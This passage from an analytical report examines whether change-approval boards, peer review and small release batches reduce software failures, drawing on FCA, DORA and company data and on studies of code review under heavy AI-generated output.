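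The number of changes is another reason for doubt. Across about 25 firms, 68,000 major changes come to roughly 2,700 per firm, or 52 a week. A single board that met for two hours a week, like the one at Washington University, would have a little over two minutes for each. Large banks may well have several boards, and members can read requests beforehand, but most of these changes seem unlikely to have received close scrutiny in a meeting.

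Counts of approvals and denials can also miss a lot of useful work. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which rules on US government requests for surveillance, addressed this problem in a letter about its own figures. It said that the government alters many applications before submitting a final version and withholds others entirely, often after learning that a judge would not approve them. Between July and September 2013, the court's involvement led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted.

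A similar count for the banks' boards would be more informative than the 93%. It would include changes that engineers revised or withdrew because of the board, and what happened when rejected changes later went live. A laboratory would need the same information to judge how well a scientist reviews an AI system's proposals, because a 97% approval rate could mean either that the proposals are good or that the scientist has stopped reading them. It is also unclear whether the third board's benefit would carry over to AI proposals. Engineers prepare better partly because they don't want to look careless in front of colleagues, and an AI system may not propose better experiments just because a person will review them.

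### Boards as flight control

The FCA suggested a more charitable explanation for the approval rate, that boards may act as "flight control" more than as a check on quality. Air traffic controllers decide when each aircraft may use the runway, and they eventually clear nearly every flight. A board that worked this way would also approve almost every change, but it would move some to another night so that they didn't conflict. The statistics may record a change moved from Tuesday to Saturday only as an approval.

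Some evidence suggests that firms need this kind of coordination. Moyle and colleagues report that dependence on other projects was the most consistent threat to a successful change, and that firms found it difficult to coordinate several streams of work. This finding concerns whole projects that wait for one another's results, a broader problem than two releases clashing on the same night. But it suggests that a reviewer who sees one change at a time will miss an important source of risk.

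A committee may not be the best way to coordinate changes. The average firm made about 95 changes a day, which gives 4,465 pairs that could in principle interfere with each other, too many to check in a meeting. A board that sees only major changes would also miss any clash between two smaller ones. If a firm kept an up-to-date record of which systems depend on which, software could compare the planned changes and flag likely clashes.

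Boards cannot schedule changes they don't know about. Most firms in the review did not track changes by their suppliers, who often failed to announce them. Out-Law reports that third parties caused 18% of the IT failures firms reported to the FCA in 2019, and that 22% of those third-party failures came from changes. Supplier changes therefore caused about 4% of all reported failures.

A scheduler needs the authority to delay a change but doesn't need to judge whether the code is sound. Scheduling and finding faults also call for different people. Workshop participants advised firms to choose board members carefully so that they could check changes thoroughly, which makes sense if the board is meant to find faults. For scheduling, it matters more that every affected area has a representative. Laboratories also need coordination, because two sensible experiments can compete for the same instrument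 or the last of a sample. Someone has to notice these conflicts whether a scientist approves experiments one at a time or as a campaign.

### Older governance and smaller releases

Some of the FCA's findings support formal oversight. Firms whose governance arrangements had existed for more than a year had a lower proportion of incidents from change than firms with newer arrangements. Governance here includes not just boards but also who is responsible for a change, how a firm tracks risks and who may challenge a decision. The finding suggests that stable rules help, perhaps because people learn how to use them, but it doesn't show that a committee vote helps.

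The causation could also run the other way. A firm is likely to overhaul its governance after a run of failed changes, so the failures may be why its arrangements are new. This could make long-standing governance look more effective in the regulator's data than it is, and could make boards look harmful in the surveys if troubled firms created them.

Firms that released smaller changes more often also had higher success rates. This finding agrees with DORA's advice and comes from firms' records in an industry where many organisations still rely on old technology. Workshop participants thought that small batches were an important reason for the success of firms using "agile" methods, in which teams deliver work in short cycles. But firms that released often also made more use of public cloud services and had less old technology, as Moyle and colleagues note. Among firms that released at least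 weekly, 78% had a mostly or fully automated release process. These differences probably account for some of the apparent benefit of small releases.

The FCA's way of counting failures may also exaggerate the benefit. Its failure rate, like the surveys' change fail rate, falls when a firm splits the same work into more changes, even if customers suffer just as many incidents.

A million records can give a precise estimate of how often changes fail across the sample, but they don't help much with comparisons between firms. Governance varies from firm to firm, and there were only about 25 firms, so a few unusually good or bad ones could produce a correlation between older governance and success.

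Firms told the FCA that major changes, especially those required by new regulations, are hard to break into smaller releases. If a law takes effect on a fixed date, a bank may have to change many connected systems at once. The FCA therefore warned against treating frequent releases as a solution for every case.

### Swedbank's unapproved change

On 28 April 2022 Swedbank, the largest bank in Sweden by number of customers, changed a central IT system to handle new EU sanctions, and someone made a manual error in the settings. Finansinspektionen's *Remark and administrative fine* (2023), the Swedish regulator's decision on the case, reports that the system then stopped about 1.7 million deposits. Almost 960,000 customers were left with incorrect balances, and about 160,000 could not make payments. The repair caused further errors, including a delay to 2.1 million payments, and the bank did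 not consider the technical problems solved until 4 May. The regulator fined the bank 850 million kronor.

Mike Long, whose company Kosli sells software that automates change controls, used the case to argue against approval boards in *This $80m Banking Incident shows that Change Controls don't work* (Long, 2023). He also cited the FCA's approval figures and the conclusion about boards in *Accelerate*, and argued that manual approvals and change meetings would not reduce risk even if people followed them exactly.

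The Swedbank case cannot show this, because the bank did not follow its process. Its rules required the board to assess and approve the change because engineers planned to make it outside the bank's normal service window, but it never went to the board. There was no formal change request, risk assessment or recovery plan. Nobody told the supplier that had built the system, even though the supplier had earlier expressed doubts. Swedbank did not dispute that it had bypassed its process.

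The board might not have prevented the outage, because it might well have missed the faulty setting. A colleague checking the values would have been more likely to notice it. But the board was also supposed to ask whether the timing was suitable, partly in view of salary payments, and the bank made the change when most people receive their salaries and pay many bills. A board that did its job might have moved the change to a quieter date and insisted on a recovery plan. Even if the error had still happened, this scheduling and preparation would probably have meant that it affected fewer people for less time.

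Swedbank said that ignoring the process had probably slowed its analysis and made the impact worse. The regulator repeated this view, but it is weak evidence about what the board would have achieved, because Swedbank was defending its procedures as adequate. Approval doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Directors of the British bank TSB agreed to the migration of customer accounts that went disastrously wrong in 2018.

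Long's stronger point is that a control is of limited use if people can bypass it unnoticed. Finansinspektionen similarly held that the law requires a bank to have both satisfactory procedures and a satisfactory way to check that staff follow them. None of Swedbank's controls detected the missing approval. Long asks how many similar changes had gone through without causing an outage, which the regulator did not answer in its decision. It treated the violation as a single event, but it had investigated only that one incident.

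After the outage, Swedbank began building a function into the system to enforce its change process. This is close to the automation Long recommends, and it would keep the board's approval but make it harder to avoid. The chemistry system that Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues describe already uses software to enforce a researcher's approvals in much the same way.

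## What the size of a change does to its review

DORA argues that slow approval pushes teams towards large, infrequent releases. When each approval takes a lot of time or effort, teams can reduce the total by combining changes into fewer releases. The FCA found that firms making smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates. The evidence on how size affects reviewers is more mixed, and it doesn't fully support the usual advice to make every change as small as possible.

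### Why costly approval produces large batches

Factory managers faced a similar problem more than a century ago. Setting up a machine to make a new part takes as long for ten parts as for a thousand. Large lots spread the set-up cost over more parts but tie up money in unsold stock. Harris (1913), in *How Many Parts to Make at Once*, worked out the lot size that balances the two costs.

In software, approval plays the role of set-up. Suppose a team finishes changes at a steady pace and collects n of them before asking for approval. Let F be the fixed cost of one approval in hours of work, such as filling in the form and attending the meeting. Each change in the batch then bears F/n. Let h be the cost of keeping one finished change waiting until the team finishes the next. The first change in a batch waits for n − 1 others and the last doesn't wait at all, so the average change waits for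 (n − 1)/2. The total cost per change is therefore

F/n + h(n − 1)/2.

As the batch grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest when adding one more change to the batch saves as much on approval as it adds in delay. That happens when F/n² = h/2, so the best batch size is about n = √(2F/h).

If h is 0.25 hours and an approval takes 8 hours of work, the best batch is √64, or 8 changes. If an approval takes half an hour, the best batch is √4, or 2 changes.

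| Changes per batch | Cost per change if approval takes 8 hours | Cost per change if approval takes 0.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 hours | 0.50 hours |
| 2 | 4.13 hours | 0.38 hours |
| 4 | 2.38 hours | 0.50 hours |
| 8 | 1.88 hours | 0.94 hours |
| 16 | 2.38 hours | 1.91 hours |

A team that submits eight changes at a time to a demanding board is therefore behaving sensibly, since submitting them one by one would more than quadruple the total burden. Telling the team to make smaller requests is unlikely to work while each approval still takes a day of effort. Modest reforms won't achieve much because the best batch size varies with the square root of the effort per approval. Halving that effort from 8 hours to 4 reduces the best batch only from 8 changes to about 6.

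The estimates of F and h can be rough. *Guides to Inventory Policy*, an article on managing stock, notes that fairly crude cost data are enough to choose a good lot size. In the example, a team that misjudged F by a factor of four would choose batches of 4 or 16 and end up about 27% above the minimum.

Batches can also grow over time. If a large release fails and the organisation adds a second committee, F might rise from 8 hours to 18, which would raise the best batch size from 8 changes to 12. *B1*, a set of notes on batch size, calls this tendency of large batches to produce larger ones a "death spiral".

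Peer review can be about as slow as a weekly board. Khare, Saini and colleagues (2025) found in *DeputyDev* that pull requests at the Indian healthcare company TATA 1mg waited an average of 73 hours before a reviewer picked them up, and that the review took another 82. The wait doesn't favour larger batches, because it delays every change equally and the author can do other work in the meantime. But interruptions add to F. Khare and colleagues cite research that an interruption takes away an average of 23 minutes of focus. If each review interrupts both the author and the reviewer once, F is about three-quarters of an hour before anyone reads the code, and the best batch is two or three changes.

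### How batching distorts failure rates

Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mierzwinski (2026), in *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection*, give a formula for the chance that a batch contains at least one faulty change. If each change i has a probability rᵢ of being faulty, and the faults are independent, that chance is 1 − Π(1 − rᵢ), where Π means multiplying the terms together. If every change has a 4% chance of being faulty, the chance is 1 − 0.96⁸, or about 28%, for a batch of eight and about 8% for a batch of two.

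Suppose two teams each make 800 changes a year, of which 32 are faulty. The first has a burdensome approval board and makes 100 releases of eight changes, of which about 28 fail. The second uses peer review and makes 400 releases of two changes, of which about 31 fail. The first team's change fail rate is 28% and the second's is 8%, even though both had the same number of faulty changes. The teams would have chosen different fail-rate bands in DORA's 2019 survey, and the board would have been associated with a higher fail rate even though it hadn't caused any failures.

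This also complicates the finding in *Accelerate* that outside approval had no correlation with the change fail rate. If boards lead to larger batches, teams with boards should have higher change fail rates even if the boards don't affect quality. A team that releases two changes at a time has a fail rate of about 8% if 4% of its changes are faulty. A team that releases eight at a time would match that rate only if about 1% of its changes were faulty. Equal change fail rates could therefore hide a large safety benefit from boards, though the survey answers were too coarse to show whether they did. A fairer comparison would use the number of failures, and the harm they did, over the same amount of work.

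### The real costs of a large batch

Large batches also have drawbacks that don't depend on how anyone counts failures. One is that rolling back a batch removes its sound changes along with the faulty ones. If each change has a 4% chance of being faulty, a sound change in a batch of eight has a 25% chance of being withdrawn because of a fault in the other seven, compared with 4% in a batch of two.

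Finding the faulty change takes extra work too. SAP tests changes to its HANA database in batches, and *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025) reports that the system finds the faulty change by bisection, repeatedly testing part of the batch to narrow down the candidates. If one of eight changes is faulty, halving the candidates each time takes three rounds. *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing* (2023) gives an example with a different search method, in which a failed batch of eight changes needs six test runs on top of the original six.

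Diagnosis is also harder for people because, as Fenton points out in *Continuous Delivery Office Hours Ep.6*, developers start new work while their changes wait for approval and become less familiar with the oldest ones. Fenton works for Octopus Deploy, which sells software for automating releases, but the point is plausible.

The formula for batch size can include the time spent on diagnosis. Suppose tracing a fault takes an hour for each change in the batch. A batch of n changes contains 0.04n faults on average, and each takes n hours to trace, which adds 0.04n hours per change. When approval takes 8 hours, this reduces the best batch only from 8 changes to 7. If checking each change took a full working day, the best batch would be 4.

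However, testing every change separately can be even worse than testing in large batches. Sayedsalehi and colleagues simulated performance testing of Mozilla's Firefox browser, using its past changes. A procedure modelled on Mozilla's current practice needed about 387,000 test runs and took an average of 6 hours to trace a slowdown to its cause. Running the full set of tests on every change needed 12.6 million runs. The machines could not keep up, and the average time rose to 3,118 hours, more than four months. People who approve changes also have limited time, so requiring a separate decision for each change could create a similar queue.

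Sayedsalehi and colleagues judged that the best overall strategy was to size batches by risk. A language model estimated each change's chance of causing a slowdown, and the software closed a batch once the estimates added up to more than a set limit. If the limit were 15%, a batch would close after four changes with a 4% risk each, or after 16 with a 1% risk each. The software also raised a change's estimated risk as the change waited, so that low-risk changes didn't wait indefinitely.

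This strategy used 32% fewer test runs than the procedure modelled on Mozilla's practice and traced slowdowns just as quickly on average. The longest search fell from 12.4 hours to 9.2. The size of these savings is uncertain, because the final test data included only 15 changes that had caused slowdowns, and the model was only moderately good at ranking changes by risk. But an organisation could use the same principle to decide how many changes one approval should cover.

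### Whether reviewers find more in small changes

A person can approve eight changes in one decision while the team still releases them one at a time. Separate releases avoid most of the extra work of rollback and diagnosis. The main remaining concern is that the person will examine each change less carefully.

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested this in an experiment with 28 professional developers and graduate students. The participants reviewed two alterations to a small computer game, which came to about 100 lines of code in seven files. The researchers had planted three bugs. Half of the participants received both alterations in one pull request, and the other half received them as two.

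| Result | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Average review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Splitting the work reduced false alarms, but the difference in bugs found was well within what chance would produce. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and even the combined pull request was fairly short. Both groups missed more than half of the bugs, so a small change can easily pass review with a fault in it.

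*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites earlier studies as showing that reviewers are significantly worse at finding defects when a pull request mixes unrelated tasks. This is partly a separate issue from size, since even a short pull request can mix unrelated tasks.

The evidence on attention is clearer. Rahman, Codabux and Roy studied 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects in *Does Order Matter?* (2026), using review comments as a sign of attention. Each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. The odds were therefore about half as high with ten files as with two, and about a fifth as high with 20. They also cite an experiment with 106 participants, in which reviewers were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file listed than in the last.

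The size of a change seems to matter slightly for automated review too. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that teams merged average-sized pull requests faster when GitHub's Copilot reviewed them, but that this advantage shrank as the amount of new code grew. The relative speed of merging fell by about 13% for a hundredfold increase in added lines. The result doesn't indicate how many bugs Copilot found.

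### Fewer escaped bugs at around ten files

Rahman and colleagues did not find that more bugs escape as pull requests get larger, which we would expect if reviewers paid less attention to each file in a large one.

They couldn't observe escaped bugs directly, so they used each file's history. If the next pull request to change a file included a bug fix to it, they assumed the earlier review had missed a bug. They identified fixes by searching the developers' descriptions of their changes for words such as "bug", "fix" and "crash". The analysis covered 756,814 cases in which a file was later changed again.

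| Files in the pull request | Share of files with an apparent escaped bug |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Over 60% |
| 10 | 35.1% |
| 20 or more | Over 59% |

Taken at face value, these figures contradict the rule that smaller pull requests are always better. If a developer put ten files in one pull request, about 3.5 of them would later need a bug fix, compared with at least six if the developer split the same files among five pull requests.

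Rahman and colleagues suggest that reviewers of very small changes lack context. For example, a reviewer who sees a new function but not the code that uses it may be unable to tell whether the function does the right thing. Reviewers of very large changes have the context but can't attend to all of it. Reviewers sometimes need to look at code outside the change. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, found that 6.5% of review comments on pull requests written by AI agents named existing code outside the change, and that this was probably an underestimate.

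The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence that ten files is safer is weak. The overall association between size and escaped bugs was small, with a Cramér's V of 0.095, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Given the depth of the dip at ten files, an association this small means that pull requests of exactly ten files contributed at most about 4% of the files analyzed. A few projects with unusual habits could have produced much of the dip.

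The measure of escaped bugs is also doubtful. It classed 57% of all the files as having an escaped bug, which seems far too high for bugs that reviewers missed in those reviews. Many of the later fixes probably dealt with older faults or new requirements. Small pull requests may also often be repairs to troublesome files that soon need another repair, in which case the files would explain the high rate far more than the size of the pull requests would. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for how complex each file was or how often developers changed it.

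The study also left out pull requests that changed only one file, so it provides no evidence about the smallest changes. It measured size by the number of files changed, but renaming something in ten files can be much easier to review than rewriting two.

In *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern across 66,318 changes to Mozilla Firefox. Changes that added more lines of code were more likely to cause a regression, meaning they broke something that had worked before, but the number of files changed made no clear difference.

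Mozilla's developers can divide a large piece of work into a "stack" of smaller, linked changes. Changes in longer stacks were more likely to cause regressions, the strongest association among the factors Kucera and colleagues listed. So dividing a large task doesn't seem to remove its risk, although the same work might have caused even more trouble as a single change.

Neither study justifies a target number of files, and Rahman and colleagues advise against one. Together, the studies suggest that each piece should be small enough to read closely but large enough to make sense by itself. The second condition also matters when a scientist has to approve one well of a 96-well plate without seeing the rest.

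### Who reviews the change

The Mozilla study mainly aimed to compare two ways of finding a reviewer. An individual request goes to a particular person, and a group request goes to a team, where any member can take it. About 63% of the changes started with individual requests only and 33% with group requests only.

Kucera and colleagues found that changes with group requests had 30% lower odds of causing a regression, after controlling for factors such as size, team and the author's experience. About 26% of all changes caused regressions. For a change with that average risk, 30% lower odds would mean a risk of about 19%. Approval times were almost the same with and without group requests.

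Group requests didn't attract more reviewers. Both kinds of request led to an average of 1.16 completed reviews per change. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that people who choose a review themselves are better suited to it than people the author picks. Someone who volunteers probably knows the code and has time to review it, whereas an author may not know who the best reviewer is. Senior Mozilla developers told the researchers that they used group requests when they were unsure whom to ask, and to spread the work more evenly.

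The study doesn't establish that group requests prevent regressions, because authors might send their most difficult changes to a particular expert, which would make individual requests look worse than they are. The statistical model also explained little of why some changes caused regressions, and all the data came from one project. Still, the result suggests that who reviews a change can matter even when the number of reviewers stays the same. Across all the changes, neither the number of reviewers nor the number of comments they made was clearly associated with regressions.

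Older research also suggests that reviewers' expertise matters. Farrag summarises several studies of human-written code from 2014 to 2016. One found more defects after release when reviewers had examined a smaller share of the changes. Another found that the share of reviewers without expertise in a part of the software was strongly related to the number of defects that later appeared there. A third found that reviewers' comments became more useful during their first year, and that the share of useful comments fell as changes touched more files.

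These findings suggest that a knowledgeable teammate is a better reviewer than a board whose members mostly work on other systems. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the parts of a system that few people understand are often old and complicated, and would probably have more defects whoever reviewed them. A board could include an expert on each system, but that expert would still need to see the code, which many boards' request forms leave out.

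## Peer review when AI writes most of the changes

Most of the surveys that favoured peer review date from before AI tools wrote much code. Developers usually review their teammates' work, so a team that hired more people gained both authors and reviewers. AI tools let each author produce far more code without giving anyone more time to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company through this change.

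### A company that ordered twice the output

The company, which the researchers don't name, sells customer-support software to other businesses and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. The researchers obtained records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who had used the tools and how heavily.

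To estimate how AI affected output, they compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after the developer first used AI. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. The analysis covered 564 developers, of whom 451 started using AI and 113 never did. This method removes lasting differences between developers and anything that affected everyone in a given month. It can't rule out that some developers began working differently for other reasons in the month they started using AI.

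Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main analysis, he and his colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output by about 46%, with most of that gain coming after months of use. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, and some of their other methods gave much smaller effects. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

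The evidence on review is weaker because the researchers had no comparison group and only described how review changed across the company. Their results mix the effect of higher volume with the effects of other changes in the same months, such as a late decision to let software approve some pull requests.

### Where the reviewing went

By the company's own labels, the share of pull requests written by AI rose from almost none to about 90%. Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, and the load per reviewer grew 2.0 times. If output per developer also doubled, the number of active developers must have grown about 1.5 times. The company therefore had about as many reviewers per author as before, but each author was giving them twice as much to review.

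He and colleagues report what share of pull requests received each kind of human review. The table applies those shares to a company whose pull requests rise from 100 to 310 a month.

| Human review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% | 50 | About 145 |
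| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests with a written comment rose roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Individual reviewers apparently did as much detailed reviewing as before, and the extra pull requests were approved without comment or left to software. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold in this example.

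Reviewers who approve a change without comment may have read it carefully, especially if an AI reviewer has already raised the obvious problems. Reviewers also don't seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code. AI-authored pull requests were as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments after adjusting for size.

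Peer review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging or closure. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank only because more changes skipped this kind of review. Critics of change-approval boards complain that the boards create long queues and that engineers find ways around them, and peer review at this company developed both problems.

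### What reviewers say about the extra work

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, provide some evidence on whether the silent approvals were careful. They interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at an unnamed large multinational software company, presumably Microsoft, where three of the four authors work and the other was an intern. They asked survey respondents with experience from before AI-assisted coding how often they now ran into various problems.

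| Problem | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

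The third row suggests that at least some silent approvals reflect a lack of time. One interviewee said authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". The last row shows an improvement, probably because AI tools write fuller descriptions than busy engineers do. Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI to review code found it slightly harder to keep up with reviews, most likely because people with a lot to review are more likely to look for help. Yet 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. These opinions are weak evidence that reviews improved. In the same survey, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. In Puppet and CircleCI's 2020 survey, the firms whose employees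 thought most highly of their approval process had some of the worst results.

AI authorship also removes information that reviewers relied on. Several interviewees had decided how closely to read a change partly by who wrote it. One said that every change now needed as much scrutiny as an intern's work, because a trusted colleague might not have read the code they submitted. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that their willingness to review an AI-written change depended on whether it had a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence of testing and someone to maintain it after merging. Reviewers did not reject AI-written changes on principle.

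Public software projects show a similar decline in review. Rahman, Alam and colleagues cite research by Duma and others which found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review. AI agents did much of the review that did happen, and people often steered the authoring agent instead of examining the code independently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that human review comments per line of code fell in leading open-source AI projects as the amount of code grew. Some of that fall could come from AI tools writing longer code for the same task, which would lower the rate even if reviewers were just as careful.

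### What flat revert rates can prove

If reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied were missing more faults, we might expect more reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Instead, reverts became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. The researchers call this a slight drift, but the share of pull requests left unmerged rose by two-thirds. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and the data can support not much more than that.

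Even if the fault rate per change stays constant, more changes mean more faults. The researchers estimate that by April 2026 AI use had multiplied each developer's pull requests by 1.8 and their reverts by 1.4. Customers of a company with 40% more reverts per developer may well have experienced more failures, even though each change was no more likely to be reverted.

The analysis also counts reverts without tracing them to the changes they undid. AI-authored pull requests were about seven percentage points less likely to be reverts themselves, but that figure doesn't measure how often AI-authored changes were later reverted.

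Developers can also repair a fault by writing new code instead of restoring the old version. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. They found that developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository within 7 or 14 days of merging AI-written code. But developers were also more likely to submit a new feature, and the two increases differed by only 0.3 percentage points at 7 days. This suggests that AI users were generally busier, rather than fixing faults in the code they had just merged. The comparison misses faults that a colleague fixed, that appeared in another repository or that took more than two weeks to surface.

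Some serious faults take much longer to appear. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a fix that Microsoft released in July 2026 to the servers in front of its Microsoft 365 services. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain type of load. It was live worldwide for more than three months before the bug contributed to a major outage in November. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, so it isn't evidence that AI-written code is worse. But under a 14-day check, the July fix would have counted as a success. At He and colleagues' company, the share of AI-authored changes rose fastest after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026, so much of the AI-written code had been running for less than six months.

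Revert rates can be even more misleading when harm is permanent. If a faulty change exposes customers' medical records for an afternoon, engineers can restore the earlier code in minutes, but they can't retrieve records that people have already copied. Like the change fail rate, the revert rate ignores severity, so the exposure counts as one revert, or none if nobody notices it.

Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month. Reviewers and tests miss 20 obvious faults, which engineers soon revert, and 2 slow or permanent ones. The number of changes then triples, and close review becomes rarer. Automated tests still keep obvious faults to 2% of changes, but the rate of slow or permanent faults doubles, from 0.2% to 0.4%. The company now has 12 slow or permanent faults a month instead of 2, but its revert rate is still 2%. These figures are invented, but the revert data don't rule out such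 a company.

The data don't show that such harm occurred either. AI reviewers may have caught what people missed, the AI-written code may have improved over the period, or human comments may never have prevented many faults of this kind. The same difficulty arises with the 2014 survey of software teams, which found that boards had a negligible effect on failed changes. Anyone who doubts that finding because the measure was too crude should be equally cautious about concluding that a company can safely do without human review because reverts stayed flat.

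*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) publishes a memo to Amazon's engineers about measuring their work. The memo says that counts of code changes and reviews, though easy to collect, are "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. The outcomes worth measuring, it says, can be delayed and hard to isolate from other trends. But it adds that the easy measures have so far correlated well with useful output.

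### DORA's surveys on AI

The AI results in DORA's recent annual surveys are less reassuring about stability. In 2024, greater use of AI was associated with lower throughput and lower stability. In 2025, it was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. The 2026 report lists the work of checking AI output as one of the drawbacks of using AI.

The reversal on speed fits what He and colleagues observed. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI and took around nine months to double, so an early survey would have reached many people before they had seen most of the benefit. The tools also improved a great deal between the two surveys.

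DORA's instability measure and revert rates cover different things, which may explain why instability continued while revert rates stayed flat. A team that repairs faults with urgent fixes would count as unstable under DORA's measure but still have a low revert rate. Larger changes could also raise the share of releases that fail, even if the code itself were no worse.

DORA's results have the usual weaknesses of surveys that compare different organisations and rely on employees' estimates. For example, struggling teams may have turned to AI to catch up. The records from He and colleagues are more reliable, but they come from a single company with generous budgets and many new repositories, and they include no data on outages. There is good reason to suspect that AI-written changes have increased failures in many organisations, but little basis for estimating by how much.

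### Did Amazon return to heavier approval?

In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several outages, one of which kept customers from checking out for about six hours. The *Financial Times* then reported that a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, had told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays both that report and Amazon's denial of any such requirement. In its own statement, Amazon also said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none had involved AI-written code.

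The sign-off rule is therefore disputed, so it is not an established case of a company returning to stricter approval. There is better evidence that Amazon tightened its checks more generally. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that CNBC obtained internal documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before release. Both accounts could be consistent with Amazon's denial, since a rule for every change to certain systems does not single out engineers who use AI.

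The Stack reports that after a separate outage, Amazon's cloud division also introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems, while denying that an AI agent had caused the outage. The division didn't specify who counted as a peer.

None of these measures is a change-approval board. A second reviewer or a senior colleague can still read the code, and the 90-day reset applied only to critical systems. The reports give no figures on whether outages became less common afterwards. Even a drop would be hard to attribute to the extra reviews, because a company that has just had an unusually bad week will probably have a better one next anyway.

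Amazon's failures came first and the stricter checks followed, which is the same sequence that could make boards look harmful in surveys.

### Whether anyone understands the change

When a person writes a change and a colleague reviews it, at least one of them usually knows what the code is supposed to do and why. If a developer submits AI-written code without reading it, the reviewer is the first person to examine it. If the reviewer is in a hurry, nobody may understand the code. The records would still show that two people took part, which could satisfy a formal requirement for separation of duties.

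In Newman and colleagues' survey, the remedy developers rated highest was having authors or AI tools check a change before asking a colleague to look at it. This returns to the author some of the work that AI had shifted to the reviewer. The ranking reflects what developers found helpful, and the researchers did not measure whether these checks reduced faults.

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking whether people at companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors would select a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. The auditors would define a piece of work by its purpose, so it might include hundreds of pull requests or AI runs. They would examine a few large pieces closely instead of many small ones superficially. The audits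 would probably be better at finding teams that no longer understand their work than at catching a particular faulty change, and most work would never be audited. There are no results yet to show whether the proposal helps.

The finding that peer review works better than a board came from teams where people wrote the changes and their colleagues could keep up with reviewing them. After the load doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month. Requiring a person to approve every AI-written change would not by itself have raised that number, and might mainly have produced more approvals without comment.

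## Software changes that could not be undone

Most measures of failed changes assume that engineers can repair the damage, usually by restoring the previous version. Sometimes this doesn't work, because the faulty version has already traded shares, moved customers' accounts or deleted data. Knight Capital, TSB and CrowdStrike all had failures of this kind, under very different approval processes. The cases can't show how often any process fails, since investigators studied them only because they went so badly. But the investigations show in detail what a reviewer could have noticed and why rollback didn't help.

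### Knight Capital's missing server

Knight Capital was a US stockbroking firm that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it updated the software that sent orders to stock exchanges, so that its customers could join a new trading programme on 1 August. The software ran on eight servers. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) that a technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth.

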